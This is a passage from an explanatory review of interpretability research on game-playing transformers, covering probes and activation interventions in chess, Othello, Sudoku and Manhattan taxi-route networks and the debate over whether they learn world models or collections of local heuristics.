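Part of this stability follows from Maia-2's design. Its early layers process the board without the rating, which affects only the two transformer layers that follow. Any concept that the early layers make readable is therefore available at every rating setting, although the later layers could still have discarded it. All 172 concepts describe the current board, so the result may not extend to plans several moves long.

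Jiao and colleagues next tested whether the activations at low ratings contain enough information to choose better moves. They retrained only the network's output layer, a set of weighted sums that turns the last activations into move scores. They trained a separate version for each of 71 concepts. In new positions, the share of best moves in the lowest rating band rose from 14.4% to 82.8%.

The new output layer still reached 80.0% in the lowest band when the team trained it only on activations from the highest setting, so it did not need to have learned the answers for low-rated activations. It had not become a better player in general either, because when the team tested each version on positions involving other concepts, the average result was worse than the original network's in every band except the lowest. The positions were favourable, since the original network found the right move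 in all of them at its highest setting. Still, a layer of weighted sums cannot calculate variations, so most of the information needed for the better moves must have been in the activations already.

Steering gave a smaller improvement. Strengthening sparse features associated with the relevant concept raised the share of best moves in the lowest band to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for random features. Probe accuracy hardly changed. Neither experiment shows how Maia-2 normally lowers its strength. It uses the same output layer at every rating, so the rating must alter the activations in a way that the concept probes don't detect.

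### Which layers does higher skill use?

In Litman's ablations of Maia-3, deeper attention heads mattered more as the rating rose, which suggests where such a change might occur. For knight forks, most of this shift happens at the lower ratings. The average depth increases by 0.17 layers between ratings of 700 and 800, but by only 0.01 between 2400 and 2500.

As the rating rises, the network keeps using an early head to find forks but relies more on two deeper ones for knight forks. The early head, in layer 2, contributes a roughly constant amount to forks by every type of piece, whatever the rating. The deeper heads, in layers 5 and 7, become four to eight times as influential on knight forks and account for about 30% of the total effect at 2500. The head in layer 5 mostly connects squares a knight's move apart. Litman tentatively suggests that the early head finds pieces worth attacking,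 while the deeper ones detect whether a knight can attack two of them.

Blunders also show the shift, even though they become less likely as the rating rises, so greater confidence does not explain it. Harder puzzles don't produce a larger shift. Relative to the best other move in the same position, the shift was 0.15 layers for checkmates in one move, 0.10 for two and 0.12 for three, with overlapping margins of error. It was 0.51 for knight forks of the king and queen. The type of move seems to matter more than the number of moves a player would have to calculate.

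These ablations measure how much each head affects a move's score, but they do not test which concepts the network encodes. They show that a head's importance depends on the test setting. Someone who tested Maia-3 only at a rating of 700 would greatly underestimate the role of the two deeper heads in its strongest knight forks.

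## Does a transformer trained on Othello moves keep track of the board?

Unlike the chess networks, the Othello network that Li and colleagues trained receives only the moves, and it computes the board from them. A weighted sum of its activations gives the state of a square with more than 99% accuracy, and changing those activations changes which moves the network predicts. The evidence that the network represents the board is strong, but researchers disagree about whether this amounts to a world model or a collection of local rules.

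### Why a list of moves does not show the board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board. Two black and two white discs fill the central squares at the start, and Black moves first. A new disc must trap at least one enemy disc between itself and another disc of its own colour along a row, column or diagonal. Every trapped disc changes colour, so a move can change discs several squares away. A player who cannot trap anything has to pass.

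In Li and colleagues' notation, letters label the rows and numbers label the columns. Black starts with discs on D4 and E5, and White with discs on D5 and E4. If Black opens on C5, the white disc on D5 is trapped between two black discs and turns black. If White then replies on C6, the white discs on C6 and E4 trap D5 along a diagonal, and it turns white again. If White replies on C4 instead, D5 stays black, so the disc's color differs between the two games even though neither list of moves includes D5.

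To find a disc's colour, a program has to replay the earlier moves in order, because which discs a move flips depends on the colours of other discs at the time. The list of moves also leaves out passes, so it does not always show who made a move.

Li and colleagues represented each of the 60 playable squares as an arbitrary word, so nothing in the input indicates that C4 is next to B4. Each of the network's eight layers computes 512 activations for every move in the list, using only that move and the ones before it.

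The team trained another network to check that the first one's 0.01% rate of illegal predictions did not come from memorising whole games. The new training set had 20 million random games, none of which began with C5, one of Black's four possible opening moves. This excluded a quarter of all possible games. The test games could not have appeared in the training data, yet the error rate was still only 0.02%. Some of the same positions may have appeared, because different orders of moves can lead to the same board.

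Checking whether the top prediction is legal is a lenient test, since the network can still give some probability to illegal moves. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) added up the probability on all illegal moves and found that the total stayed low for most of the game but reached 7.1% by move 58. Garg tested the network on 1,000 new games and found that its top prediction was legal 99.94% of the time overall, but 98.67% of the time after a pass.

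### Looking for the discs

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. They tried linear probes and a more powerful kind with an extra layer:

g(h) = W₁ max(0, W₂h)

Here h is the list of activations, and W₂ computes weighted sums of them. The maximum replaces negative sums with zero, and W₁ combines the resulting values into a score for each of the three answers. The table gives the lowest error rate that each kind of probe reached at any layer.

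| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probe does hardly better than the linear one on a network with random weights, so it can't be computing the flips by itself. After the network is trained on random games, the nonlinear probe's error falls to 1.7%, while the linear probe improves only slightly. The team concluded that the trained network represents the board in a nonlinear form.

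The championship network was trained on far fewer games, about 140,000 minus those the team set aside for testing. Its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time. The championship games also differ from the other set because experts chose the moves to win, so the table does not show how much of the gap comes from the number of games.

### Flipping one disc inside the network

To test whether the network uses the board, the team applied the method that trains a network, but kept the weights fixed and adjusted the activations until the probe reported one disc in the opposite colour:

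h′ = h − α ∂L/∂h

L measures how far the probe's answer is from the altered board, and α sets the size of each step. When the team edited only one layer, the next layer often restored the original disc because it could still use unedited activations. The team therefore repeated the change at each layer from the middle of the network to the end.

Flipping a disc changes which moves are legal. If the altered board has N legal moves, the team took the network's N most probable moves and counted as errors both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. Both sets contain N moves, so each wrong move counts as two errors. Judged against the altered board, the network averaged 2.68 errors before the team changed its activations and 0.12 afterward, which is about one wrong move in every 17 positions.

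The team also tried 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach. The average number of errors was even lower on these, 0.06 compared with 2.59 without the change. This is the strongest result in the study, because correlations between moves in the training games don't directly show which moves are legal on boards that no game can reach.

The same technique shows which squares a prediction depends on. Li and colleagues flipped each disc in turn and recorded how much less likely the network's chosen move became. In the network trained on random games, the discs that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other discs mattered too, as we would expect if that network had learned something about good play.

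### Mine and theirs instead of black and white

The linear probes had failed because of their labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). The best accuracy of a linear probe rose from 75% to 99.6%. These labels suit the task better because the network predicts both players' moves with one set of weights, and the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when discs are labelled this way.

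A small example shows why the choice of labels matters. For a given disc, let m be +1 if it belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let p be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc's colour, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is then m × p.

| Whose disc (m) | Who moves next (p) | Colour (m × p) |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (mine) | +1 (Black) | +1 (black) |
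| −1 (theirs) | −1 (White) | +1 (black) |
| +1 (mine) | −1 (White) | −1 (white) |
| −1 (theirs) | +1 (Black) | −1 (white) |

Suppose a linear probe could read m and p, and some weighted sum am + bp + k was positive for every black disc and negative for every white one. For the two black cases, the sum is a + b + k and −a − b + k. These add up to 2k, so k must be positive. For the two white cases, the sum is a − b + k and −a + b + k. These also add up to 2k, so k must be negative. No choice of a, b and k can satisfy both conditions.

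The extra layer of a nonlinear probe removes the problem, because for these values

m × p = max(0, m + p) + max(0, −m − p) − 1

This equals 1 when m and p match and −1 when they differ. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe had probably learned some version of this conversion, and so computed a small part of the concept itself. The network had already computed the flips, and the probe only translated the labels.

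Labeling discs "mine" or "theirs" also made the model's internal board simpler to change. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for "mine" or "theirs" to the activations at every layer, which produced 0.10 errors on average, about the same as the earlier method. Adding the direction for "empty" erased a disc, with only 0.02 errors.

The network seems to build the board in stages. Occupied squares come first, because a square stays occupied once someone has played there. After the attention part of the first layer, a probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. Some attention heads draw only on the current player's earlier moves and others only on the opponent's, which would help the network tell the two players' discs apart. The activations also mark which discs the latest move has flipped. When Nanda and colleagues subtracted that mark for a single disc,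 the network's predictions mostly matched a board on which the disc had not flipped, although they averaged 0.49 errors, more than when the disc's colour was changed directly.

From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves are increasingly often readable at an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in the game, few squares are empty and many of those are legal moves, so the network may have a shortcut that needs only part of the board. Changing a disc still worked in these positions, with 0.11 errors, so the board affects late predictions even if the network has other ways to reach them.

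### Does the network represent squares and colours separately?

A linear probe for the whole board uses 192 directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, asked whether these directions are unrelated or come from a smaller set of parts. Their probe learns one list of numbers for each square (r) and one for each state (f), and scores each combination as

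score = rᵀ B f

where B is a table of numbers that the probe computes from the activations. The probe reached 99% accuracy with 52 numbers for each square and two for each state. It had 56,582 adjustable numbers, compared with 98,304 for the linear probes. When the team used it to change discs in the network's activations, the predicted moves matched the new board almost perfectly.

Much of the saving would happen for any network, though, because only the differences between a square's three scores affect the answer, and two numbers are enough to express them. This alone would bring the total down to about 65,500, without any sharing between square and colour. The lists for the squares are better evidence. Lee and colleagues plotted them in three dimensions and found a curved surface that followed the rows and columns of the board, although the network's input contains no geometry.

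### A board whose discs never flip

Most of these studies compare a probe on the trained network with one on random weights. Garg used a harder comparison, training decoders on a record of who placed each disc that left out all flips. Such a record still gets much of the board right, since many squares are empty and some discs keep their original colour. The decoders reached about 80% accuracy, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common state. The baseline for this test is therefore about 80%, and the maximum is 100%, because the moves fully determine the board.

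| Probe | Floor | Accuracy | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or white, linear | 80% | 74% | None (below the floor) |
| Black or white, nonlinear | 80% | 89% | 45% |
| Mine or theirs, linear | 81% | 99% | 92% |

The linear probe for black and white is less accurate than a baseline that records who placed each disc and ignores flips. Combining the activations with that record did not improve on the record alone, so a linear probe gets nothing about absolute colour from this network beyond what the placements already give. The linear probe for mine and theirs closes nearly the whole gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy, which is much better evidence that the network computes flips than the raw 99% accuracy.

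The nonlinear probe's 45% probably understates what the network represents, because Garg trained the probes on only about 4,700 positions for each square. Li and colleagues' probe was 98.3% accurate and would have recovered about nine-tenths of the gap against the same floor. All these shares would be lower against a floor that included a rough guess at the flips, which Garg did not test.

### Do other language models learn the same thing?

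Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including GPT-2, Llama-2 and Mistral, on Othello moves. After training on all the random games, every model's next move was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. With only 2 million games, the error rates were between 8% and 17%. When models trained on all the games generated two moves in a row, their error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%.

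Earlier training on ordinary language did not generally help. With 20,000 random games, six of the seven models made more illegal moves if they had first learned from text than if they started from random weights.

Yuan and Søgaard gave two models the same games and looked for a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, instead of training probes for the board. The similarity after mapping ranged from 73% to 97% for models trained on random games. They consider this stronger evidence for a representation of the board than the probes gave, but it is hard to agree because they compared models trained on only 20,000 games, whose next moves were still illegal 27% to 38% of the time. An accurate board can't explain the similarity of models that had not yet learned the rules. Two networks that read the same moves could also match because both record which squares are occupied. The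 study's more useful result is that quite different transformers can all learn to play legally.

Even a very small transformer seems to represent the board. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), Hazineh and colleagues found a linear representation of the board in a transformer with one layer and one attention head, though it was clearer in deeper networks.

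A network may keep track of the board partly because doing so helps with many later predictions, not just the next. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) tested this with "myopic" training, in which the computation at each move is trained to improve only the prediction made there. Probes recovered much less of the board from the myopic network. But that network also trained less stably and predicted moves less well, so the weaker board representation could be due to poorer learning in general.

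### A chess network trained on text

*MetaOthello* (2026) trains networks like Li and colleagues' on several sets of rules at once. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) instead uses chess, with human games in place of random ones. Earlier attempts to find and change the board representation in the championship Othello network had given poor results, and Karvonen suspected that the network had trained on too few games. Lichess provided 16 million chess games, about 120 times as many.

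The networks predict the next character in the written record of a chess game, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", so they have to learn even that "N" and "f3" belong to one move. The larger of the two, with 16 layers, made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against the weakest setting of Stockfish 16. In a sample of 100 games, every game differed from all those in the training data by the tenth turn, so the network was not repeating games from memory.

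Following the Othello result, Karvonen trained one set of linear probes for White's moves and another for Black's, to identify which of twelve kinds of piece, if any, stood on each square. The probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75% on a network with random weights. If errors were independent, they would get all 64 squares right in only about 77% of positions (0.996⁶⁴ ≈ 0.77).

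To test whether the network used this board, Karvonen picked a piece the network was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece. Before the subtraction, only 40.5% of the network's moves were legal on a board without the piece, mostly because it kept moving the missing piece. The subtraction raised this to 92.0%. The method was less precise than in Othello, since deleting one pawn also made the other pawns harder to read.

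Human games, unlike random ones, have players of different strengths. Weaker players choose different moves, so estimating a player's strength should improve the network's predictions. Although the network was never given any ratings, Karvonen's probe could tell players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a network with random weights.

The estimate of skill also affects how the network plays. Karvonen averaged the network's activations over games by strong players and over games by weak ones, and used the difference as a direction for skill. Subtracting this direction cut the larger network's win rate against Stockfish from 69.6% to 11.9%. Adding it helped only slightly in normal games, but much more in games that began with 20 random moves, where the win rate rose from 16.7% to 43.2%. A likely explanation is that the random moves resemble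 bad play, so the network predicts more bad play, and adding the direction corrects this. The network may therefore be able to play better than a low win rate suggests, much as Maia-2 can when it is set to a low rating.

Karvonen tested the board probes only on human games, where familiar openings and typical arrangements of pieces make many squares easy to guess. In *Chess-World-Model*, Walker and Lyons (2026) show that tests on human games can miss differences between networks. They trained several kinds of network directly to output the full state of a chess game from its moves, then tested them on human games and on random legal ones. The differences between designs had mostly disappeared on human games by about 18 million parameters, but clear differences remained on random games of the same length even at about 43 million. Testing Karvonen's network on random games would similarly show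 how well it can follow the rules in unfamiliar positions.

It is also less clear how a chess network computes its board than how the Othello network does. However, in *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations*, Mei proposes an algorithm for a chess network trained on the same kind of text.

### Sudoku and the choice of concepts

A Sudoku network represents its grid differently from the Othello and chess networks, which represent the board square by square, as people draw it. In Sudoku, the solver fills a 9 by 9 grid so that every row, column and 3 by 3 box contains each digit once. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer on written solutions, each a list of which digit goes in which cell. The transformer solved 97.5% of new puzzles.

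Linear probes for the digit in each cell reached at most about 80% accuracy. But probes for whether a given row, column or box already contained a given digit were perfect in the middle layers, for all 243 combinations of the nine digits with the 27 rows, columns and boxes. Probes for whether a digit could still go in an empty cell were also perfect in some of these layers.

The last result follows from the one before it. For a given cell and digit, let r, c and b be 1 if the digit is already in the cell's row, column and box respectively, and 0 if not. The digit can go in the cell only when r + c + b = 0, which a weighted sum can detect. These three numbers are not enough to determine what the cell contains. For the digit 5, all three are 1 if the cell contains a 5, but also if the cell is empty and there is a 5 elsewhere in its row, its column and its box.

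These perfect scores required less computation than tracking the Othello board, because a digit placed in Sudoku never changes. Whether row 3 contains a 9 depends only on whether one of nine possible placements is in the list. The list gives the digit in each cell just as directly, but that digit is harder to read from the network. The network seems to put information in the form the puzzle's rules require. In Othello, legality depends on individual discs, so that form happens to match the squares people see.

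To check that the network uses these facts, Kniazev and Fijalkow changed them inside the network so that the row, column and box seemed to already contain the digit it was about to place. At layer 4, this changed the network's top prediction in more than 99% of cases. The new prediction was a valid move on the real board 73% of the time, so the network could usually still find a valid move after the change. They tested only one network with one intervention method, and networks with other designs might represent the puzzle differently.

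The last layer also contains 91 activations that each respond when one particular cell has only one possible digit left. The team took boards with two such cells and replaced the activation for one of them with its average value. The probability of filling that cell correctly fell by 0.59 on average, while the score for the other cell hardly changed.

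## Is the Othello network's board a world model or a collection of local rules?

The Othello network's board may be both a world model and a collection of local rules, because people use "world model" for at least three claims. The first is that the network encodes the board, so that its activations contain the state of every square and its predictions depend on those activations. The second is that it computes the board by one general procedure, with the same rule for flipping discs everywhere. The third and most ambitious is that it uses the board when it learns something new. The probes and interventions on the Othello network are strong evidence for the first claim. They don't establish the other two, because a probe doesn't show how the network computed the board, and none of those experiments gave the network a new task.

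### Neurons that follow local rules

In 2024, a group of student researchers investigated how the network computes the board. According to Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, they concluded that it combines many independent rules of thumb, each for a small part of the board, and called this collection a "bag of heuristics".

The students examined neurons, the units in a layer's feed-forward part. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the activations it receives and, if the sum is high enough, adds a fixed direction to the layer's output. One of the team's notes, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, traces a neuron in the second layer that follows this rule:

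if the last move was A4, and there are discs on B4 and C4, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs"

A4 is on the top edge, and the other squares lie below it in the same column. Suppose Black plays A4 when B4, C4 and D4 hold white discs and E4 holds a black one. The three white discs turn black. White moves next, and from White's side these discs now belong to the opponent, so the rule is right. Now suppose instead that D4 is empty and A4 is legal only because it traps a white disc along the top row. The discs on B4 and C4 stay white, so the rule is wrong about both.

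In 50 test games, the neuron stayed inactive in the six where B4 or C4 was empty. A neuron in the first layer suppresses it when B4 is empty. In seven other games, it was active even though B4 or C4 still belonged to the player about to move. Later layers corrected the mistake each time, by the fifth of the network's eight layers. The rule is one of many influences on the network's estimate for C4. In the game that the note covers in most detail, it accounted for 20% to 25% of the change in that estimate between the first two layers.

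The network seems to find legal moves in a similar way. The students counted 1,036 arrangements of discs that can make a move legal, and looked for neurons that detect them. They scored each neuron by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the Othello network, 610 neurons each detect a group of arrangements that make the same move legal, with an F1 above 0.99. Neurons in three of the later layers covered 75% of all the arrangements at this threshold. Removing such neurons from the middle layers lowered the probability of the corresponding move by an average of 1.5 percentage points and barely affected other moves. The small effect suggests that no single neuron decides whether a move is legal.

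Later studies found many more units that follow short rules. According to Zhang (2026), *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* described nearly half the neurons in one late layer fairly well, using at most four yes-or-no questions for each. Zhang trained transcoders on a network that plays Othello on a 6 by 6 board. Simple rules matched 58.1% of the sparse features almost perfectly in the first layer, but only 1.8% in the last. The late layers may do something more general, or Zhang's list of facts about the game may have left out the ones they use. Zhang estimates that the list was inadequate for 13% to 20% of the features.

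### A dispute about single neurons

*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, which grew out of a bachelor's thesis, explains part of the computation differently. It proposes that attention heads copy each disc's colour from earlier moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to any move that flipped the disc. The feed-forward part would then only have to place the new disc and flip the ones it traps. In one example, the network wrongly marked D3 as white at one move but recovered the right colour at the next, from a flip three moves back.

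Copying works much the same way for every square, so it looks more like a general procedure than the A4 rule does. But it is only an approximation, and a reconstruction based on it matched the real attention layers on the colour of 82% of occupied squares.

The author also tested whether single neurons carry out the flips. Each candidate rule specified a disc at the end of a line, a direction and the number of discs to flip. For every move, the author kept only the neurons associated with the rules that applied and set all the others to their average activation. If the kept neurons did the flipping, the network should still have flipped the right discs. It did no better than with every neuron set to its average, except in later layers, where the author had kept many neurons.

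The author calls this mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons carry out readable rules, and notes that the code may have a bug. The test covered only one type of rule. Failing to find such rules in individual neurons also doesn't show that the network uses a general procedure, because groups of neurons could carry out local rules together.

### Are local rules the best the network can do?

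Some readers of the students' work replied that a network with a fixed number of layers may have no better option than combining many rules of thumb. Each move's flips depend on the board before it, and the network has only eight layers for a chain of up to 60 moves. If it finishes each board at layer 6, it can't use the finished board for move 29 until layer 7, which is too late to help with the board for move 30. It therefore has to work from partial results that are probably right, and combining rules of thumb is a sensible way to do that.

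Another reader pointed out that an ordinary program for finding legal moves would also look like many local checks if a machine ran all its loops at once. On this view, the list of rules counts as a general procedure if a short description can generate it. The A4 rule would be part of such a procedure if the network had matching rules for the other columns and edges. The students reported that their neuron's rule does not apply to other parts of the board, but other neurons could implement shifted copies of it.

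The network would have to learn each of those copies separately, because its input gives every square an arbitrary name. The networks that play Sokoban don't have this problem, since they apply the same weights at every square. Part of what looks like a lack of generality may therefore come from the transformer's design.

An exact procedure is still possible despite the limit on depth. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that transformers with few layers can in principle track any system with a finite number of states. But for a game with as many possible boards as Othello, such a network might have to be enormous. The neuron studies are therefore moderate evidence that the network doesn't use one general procedure. They aren't evidence against an encoded board, because the local rules are part of how the network produces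 that encoding.

### Testing whole sequences of moves

Vafa and colleagues tested for world models without examining activations. They argued that checking whether a model's next move is legal is too easy a test to pass, and illustrated this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that always gives every column the same probability has no information about the board, but it still predicts a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

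They proposed two stricter tests. For compression, they took two move sequences that lead to the same state, sampled 30 continuations that the network accepted after one sequence, and checked whether it also accepted them after the other. The pair failed if the network rejected any of them. For distinction, they took two different states and found continuations that are legal from only the first. The score is the share of these continuations that the network accepts from the first state and rejects from the second.

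They applied both tests to Li and colleagues' two Othello networks and to transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. The taxi networks received a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "southeast", and learned to predict the next turn. The three sets of routes were shortest paths, shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths, and random walks.

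| Network and training data | Compression | Distinction |
|---|---|---|
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Manhattan, shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Manhattan, altered shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Manhattan, random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The Othello network trained on random games passes nearly perfectly. When the team replaced a tenth of its moves with random legal ones, it still completed 97% of games without an illegal move, compared with 5% for the network trained on championship games. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, Vafa explains that random players make even the bad moves that champions avoid, so their games show the full range of possibilities.

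These results strengthen the case that the random-game network encodes the board, because they cover long continuations and do not depend on a probe. They can't show how the network computes the board, since a large enough collection of local rules would pass the same tests.

The taxi networks did much worse, although nearly all their predicted turns were legal and a probe could read the taxi's location from their activations with over 90% accuracy. To see what the networks had learned, the team drew the map that their routes implied, adding a street wherever a network made an impossible turn. This map had streets that pointed the wrong way and passed over one another. Random errors alone did not explain this, because when the team corrupted routes from the true map at the same rate, the map drawn from those routes was much closer to Manhattan.

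### An accurate map behind the wrong turns

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the taxi network trained on random walks. They computed a direction for each intersection by averaging the network's activations when the taxi was there and subtracting the average over all intersections. Using these directions, they could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy.

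To test whether the network uses these directions, the researchers changed its internal representation of the taxi's location but left the input route unchanged. They subtracted the direction for the current intersection and added the direction for another intersection one turn from the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the network then output the turn that would reach the destination from the new location. Directions for random intersections produced that turn in only 8% of cases.

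The network also represents how streets connect. When the team added the activation direction for an intersection and then gave the network a turn, the activation direction for the correct next intersection grew most in 76.6% of cases. Another part of the activations, called a goal compass by the team, represents which way the destination lies. Without it, the network still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

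The failures seem to come from the way the network stores the map. It packs 4,516 intersections into a small part of its activations, so the directions that represent them overlap. The signal for the taxi's true location is usually strong enough to prevent errors, but it weakens when the taxi has made at least 60 turns and is still at least 20 turns from its destination. A wrong intersection can then have the strongest signal, and the network makes a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. Such positions almost never occur in training, but they make up 5.4% of the positions in the rides behind the strange map.

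This also changes how to interpret the compression test. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same place. The network located the taxi correctly at the end of both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. Those pairs failed because the continuations led into unfamiliar conditions, where the network later lost track of the taxi's position. When the team kept the same routes but moved the destination farther away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

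Keeping the location signal strong throughout a ride raised the share of rides without an impossible turn from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. Much of the compression failure remains, though the intervention may be imperfect.

The results show that a network can encode an accurate map, use it and still fail a test of behaviour. But the original criticism still applies to the two taxi networks trained on shortest paths, where the team could reliably identify only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections. Manhattan also can't be used to test whether a network has a general procedure of the kind that Othello allows, because no short rule generates the city's streets and even a perfect map has to be largely a list of local facts.

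### Does the network rely on the board in new tasks?

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested the most ambitious claim with an inductive bias probe, which trains networks further on small new tasks. A few examples never determine a single answer for new inputs, so how a network extends them shows which inputs it tends to treat as alike. A network that relies on a world model should treat two inputs alike when they lead to the same state.

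For Othello, the team made up 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. In every dataset, each board had a random label of 0 or 1, and any two sequences of moves that led to the same board had the same label. The team trained a fresh copy of the network on each dataset and recorded its predictions for other sequences. Two measures summarise the results:

R = the probability that predictions for x and x′ match, when both lead to the same board

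D = 1 − the probability that they match, when x and x′ lead to different boards

Suppose two orders of the same moves lead to the same board and a third leads to a different one. If a network relies on the board and is trained to label the first order 1, it should also predict 1 for the second, which raises R. Its prediction for the third should vary from dataset to dataset, which raises D. A network that always predicted 1 would have a perfect R but a D of 0, so both scores are needed to show reliance on the board. The team rescaled R and D so that 0 means no information about the state and 1 is perfect.

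### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

To apply the method to planets, the team simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions for new solar systems had an r² above 0.9999. Under Newton's laws, the bodies' motion depends on their masses, relative positions and relative velocities. When the team trained the network on small datasets based on these quantities, it often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar states.

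The team then trained the network to predict gravitational force, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For our solar system, the network learned from 1% of the true forces and predicted the rest poorly. In a larger experiment with 10,000 solar systems, the team used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. It found a different formula for each of five samples of the network's predictions, and none resembled Newton's. One was

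F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which doesn't even depend on distance. A simpler model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time, so the task itself was possible.

A planet's path around a much heavier sun reveals almost nothing about the planet's own mass, which the force depends on. This could make it unfair to expect the network to know the force, but in the larger experiment, the training data included two known forces from every test system, so the network mostly had to learn the effect of distance. The network still did not recover the law when tried on systems of two bodies with similar masses.

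The experiment is good evidence that a network can predict accurately without organising what it has learned around the underlying law. The team notes that Kepler could predict orbits from their geometry before Newton explained them. The team judged the network by its predictions after further training, so the experiment does not establish what the network's activations contain.

### Grouping boards by their legal moves

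On Othello, the team compared networks already trained to predict moves with networks of the same design that learned the new tasks from random weights. The team tested transformers and four other designs that read a sequence one item at a time and carry a summary forward.

| Design | R from random weights | R after Othello training | D from random weights | D after Othello training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
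| Transformer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| RNN | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Mamba | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

Othello training made all five models worse at telling boards apart. It also made four of them more likely to give the same answer for the same board, so they seem to have carried over something useful, but the transformer became no more consistent.

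The random labels partly explain the low D. Two boards that differ by one disc are as likely to have opposite labels as equal ones, but a network that represents each disc separately will tend to treat such boards alike, even if it represents both perfectly. The transformer's unchanged R is harder to reconcile with an accurate board representation, which should have helped it recognise the same position after a different order of moves.

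However, the test is narrow, because all its inputs came from 210 openings that used the same ten moves in different orders. The team chose these openings so that a network could not succeed just by noticing which moves two games had in common. They also used a different transformer from the one Li and colleagues trained. The paper gives the share of the new transformer's top predictions that were legal moves as about 90% in one place and nearly 100% in another. If the lower figure is right, it may have encoded the board less accurately than the original network.

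The team suspected that the networks were grouping boards by their legal next moves. Two boards can differ in the colour of a disc and still allow the same moves. Among pairs of different boards, every network made more similar predictions when the two boards had the same legal moves than when they did not. The team also trained networks to output the whole board. Even when the predicted board was wrong, it often allowed the same moves as the real one.

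This fits the original training, which rewards a network for predicting legal moves. But such grouping can coexist with a more detailed representation. Beckmann and colleagues found that intersections with the same legal turns have similar directions in the taxi network, although it can still distinguish nearly all of them. The grouping helps because a network that confuses two such intersections will still make a legal turn. During training, the network learned which turns were legal before it could reliably distinguish individual intersections.

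So the grouping is not evidence against an encoded board, but it is evidence against the claim that the network relies on the full board in new tasks. Beckmann and colleagues did not train their network on a different task, so their results don't rebut that evidence.

### How others interpret the results

Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes did not convince Mitchell at first, because the probe itself might compute the board from a compressed list of moves. The linear probes that Nanda and colleagues introduced changed Mitchell's mind, especially after Mitchell and collaborators tried and failed to disprove the result. Mitchell accepts that the network encodes the board and uses it to predict moves.

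Mitchell is less convinced that this is a world model in a fuller sense, which would also have to be abstract and easy to use for answering new questions. If the students are right about the local rules, the network's board is more like Ptolemy's ancient astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions by adding circles to circles, than like an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. Mitchell made this comparison in February 2025, before the orbit experiment and the re-examination of the taxi network.

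Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* contrasts the confidence of prominent researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever with the evidence for heuristics. It concludes that today's generative systems appear to learn bags of heuristics instead of world models. As an example, it says that the performance of a network trained on Manhattan routes collapsed when researchers blocked 1% of the streets. In the actual test, researchers replaced 1% of the network's turns with other legal ones. This reduced the share of valid routes from 99% to 69% for the network trained on shortest paths, but the network trained on random walks still completed 99% of its routes.

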